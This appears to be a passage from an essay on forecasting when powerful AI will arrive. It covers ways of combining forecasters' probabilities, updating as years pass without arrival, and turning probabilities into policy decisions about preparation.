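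Forecasters also copy each other. If Ann moves her date toward Bob's, and Bob then takes Ann's new date as support for his own, both become more confident without learning anything about AI. A commenter on Ord's *Broad Timelines* tries to prevent such "deference cascades" by publishing a number close to what he would believe before considering other people's opinions. It would help if more forecasters gave their estimates from both before and after considering others' opinions.

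The combined probability also depends on what the forecasters believed before they saw their evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which two experts each put an event at 25%, based on independent evidence. If both started at 50%, each found evidence against the event, and their combined evidence should bring you down to 10%. If both started at 10%, each found evidence for it, and you should go up to 50%. If they had the same evidence, you should stay at 25%. You can't tell these cases apart from the final probabilities alone, so it helps to ask every forecaster what they believed before and what changed their mind.

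### Three ways to average

Often you know only the final numbers, and the best you can do is some form of average. You can add up the probabilities and divide by the number of forecasters. You can also average the odds by multiplying them together and taking the root, which is a cube root if there are three forecasters. Or you can use a weighted average that gives a larger share to forecasters with better records.

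The table uses three invented forecasts, weighted 20%, 50% and 30% in that order. It then divides the lowest forecast by ten.

| Method | Forecasts of 50%, 10% and 1% | Forecasts of 50%, 10% and 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 20% | 20% |
| Average the odds | 9% | 5% |
| Take the middle forecast | 10% | 10% |
| Weight by record | 15% | 15% |

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that averaging log odds can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose three forecasters divide the future into "by 2029", "2029 to 2036" and "later". Each gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the others. Averaging the log odds gives every period 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%, even though one of them must happen. Averaging the probabilities gives each period exactly a third. It also makes sense if one of the forecasters has the right theory and you don't know which.

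A commenter on the essay gives an opposing example. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and a tenth person puts it at one in ten. The average probability is about one in 100, so lottery tickets look like a bargain.

Across 847 settled yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, averaging odds did slightly better than averaging probabilities, with a Brier score of 0.130 against 0.138 (lower is better). Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the scores to 0.116 and 0.122, respectively. The weighting therefore made about twice as much difference as the method of averaging.

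Weighting forecasters by their track records is harder for AI, because those records depend on the period. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment on forecasts of benchmark scores that Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, ran from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and still did so in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had improved.

For forecasts of a country of geniuses, averaging probabilities seems a better default than averaging odds. Amodei and LeCun disagree because they have rival theories of what language models can become, and at most one of those theories is right. Averaging odds suits forecasters who share a theory and differ only over details. If the two methods give very different answers, it's more honest to report both.

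### A year without arrival

Suppose a forecaster gives powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving within three years, spread evenly, a 40% chance over the following seven years, and a 10% chance after that. If the first year passes without it, the 16.7 points assigned to that year drop out. The next two years then hold 33.3 of the remaining 83.3 points, so the chance of arrival in those two years is 40%.

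| Years passed | Chance in the next year | Chance by the original deadline | Chance within the next three years | Ratio needed to say "50% within three years" again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 50% | 50% | none |
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 47% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 42% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 11% | passed | 34% | 1.9 |

A forecaster who says "50% within three years" and repeats it a year later therefore needs only a little new evidence, because the new period adds a year to which they had already given some probability. By the third repetition, the evidence since the first forecast must be nearly twice as likely if powerful AI is near as if it isn't.

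The second and third columns move in opposite directions for the first two years, which many people find strange. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) studies the same pattern in searches for lost objects. In a version on the mathematics page *Diminishing Hopes*, from Cut the Knot, a document has an 80% chance of being in one of a desk's eight drawers. After seven drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that it is in the desk has fallen to one in three, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from one in ten to one in three. Similarly, as years pass without human-level AI, a forecaster can correctly raise the probability that it arrives in the next year while becoming less confident that it will arrive on time.

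Amodei gave his forecast in February 2026. If his 50% applied to three years and he spread it evenly, ten months without powerful AI should have lowered his probability that it arrives by February 2029 to about 42%. To still say 50%, he would need the events of those ten months, such as the Riemann proof and METR's findings, to be together about 1.4 times as likely if powerful AI were coming by 2029 as if it weren't. That is modest, but the evidence has to be stronger than what he already expected in February. If he had expected AI to prove a famous theorem this year whether or not powerful AI was coming by 2029, the proof would not raise his probability.

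### From a probability to a decision

Two people can agree on a probability and still be right to act differently. A precaution is roughly worth taking when the chance of needing it is greater than its cost divided by the loss it would prevent. If a government can spend $10 billion to prevent $500 billion of damage, it should do so at any probability above 2%. The company in the earlier example, which risked bankruptcy by ordering too much compute, should have placed the larger order only if the probability was above about 67%. Someone who puts the probability at 20% should therefore support the government's spending but oppose the company's larger order.

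Long projects need a similar calculation. In an interview recorded in July 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord estimated that the risk of being overtaken by AI might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth, or even half. That is a good reason to choose a quick project over a long one of similar quality, but not over one that would do ten times as much good. He thinks people often choose the plan they would regret least, because they would feel foolish if AI made years of their work obsolete. The person who replied to *Broad Timelines* disagrees about the emphasis. He gives full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five, and argues that work aimed at an early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at a late arrival is less often useful if AI comes early.

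Different people can prepare for different dates. Ord points out that Kokotajlo's probabilities in early 2026 implied a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later still. A policy that only this administration would carry out would be useless in most of those cases, and a policy that takes ten years to set up would be useless if transformative AI arrives in two years.

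Sarma and colleagues, who proposed milestones for revising long timelines, also match the timing of each policy to the evidence it needs:

- **Security.** Governments should respond when a company first demonstrates a dangerous ability, even if it hasn't released the model.
- **Research and infrastructure.** Funding should continue steadily whatever the forecasts say, because starting and stopping is expensive.
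- **Jobs.** Governments can wait for measurable effects before they pay for large programs, but they need years to build the systems that deliver unemployment insurance and retraining.

But they warn against automatic triggers. AI has passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to last for years, and policy didn't change dramatically after any of these milestones. People dispute what a threshold means once AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. A trigger that forces a meeting within 30 days is therefore more realistic than one that forces a particular law, although the meeting can end without a decision.

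### Small chances of very large losses

The usual argument for preparing early is that preparing too late could do more harm than preparing too soon. If powerful AI arrives in 2029 and nobody has prepared, the harm could be enormous. If it arrives in 2050, governments will have paid early for expertise and testing that they would need anyway.

Sarma and colleagues also note that money spent preparing for an early arrival can't go to present problems, and that hasty rules may favor large companies that can afford lawyers, discourage open-source developers and prevent research without anyone knowing what was lost. They add that, taken to extremes, the argument that being unprepared is worse than preparing needlessly can justify almost any amount of spending, since a big enough disaster outweighs any expense.

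Ord notes that even a 1% chance of human extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. By the same reasoning, a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and anyone can invent a disaster and claim it has a one-in-a-million chance of happening.

The value of a particular measure, however, depends on how much it lowers the risk. If a $10 billion program cut a 1% risk of extinction to 0.999%, it would prevent 80,000 expected deaths at $125,000 each, which is cheap by the standards of most safety regulation. If it cut the risk by only a ten-thousandth as much, each death prevented would cost $1.25 billion. Supporters of a program rarely know which figure is closer to the truth, and some measures could increase the risk, for example by letting a more reckless developer take the lead.

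The objection is strong against unlimited spending and against precautions for one-in-a-million events. It is a much weaker reason to do nothing about the possibility of powerful AI by 2029, since even Ord, whose median is 2038, gives about a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years. At that probability, governments don't need to appeal to the risk of extinction to justify hiring people who can test advanced models. Strict limits on all AI development need a stronger case, because they cost far more if the forecast is wrong.
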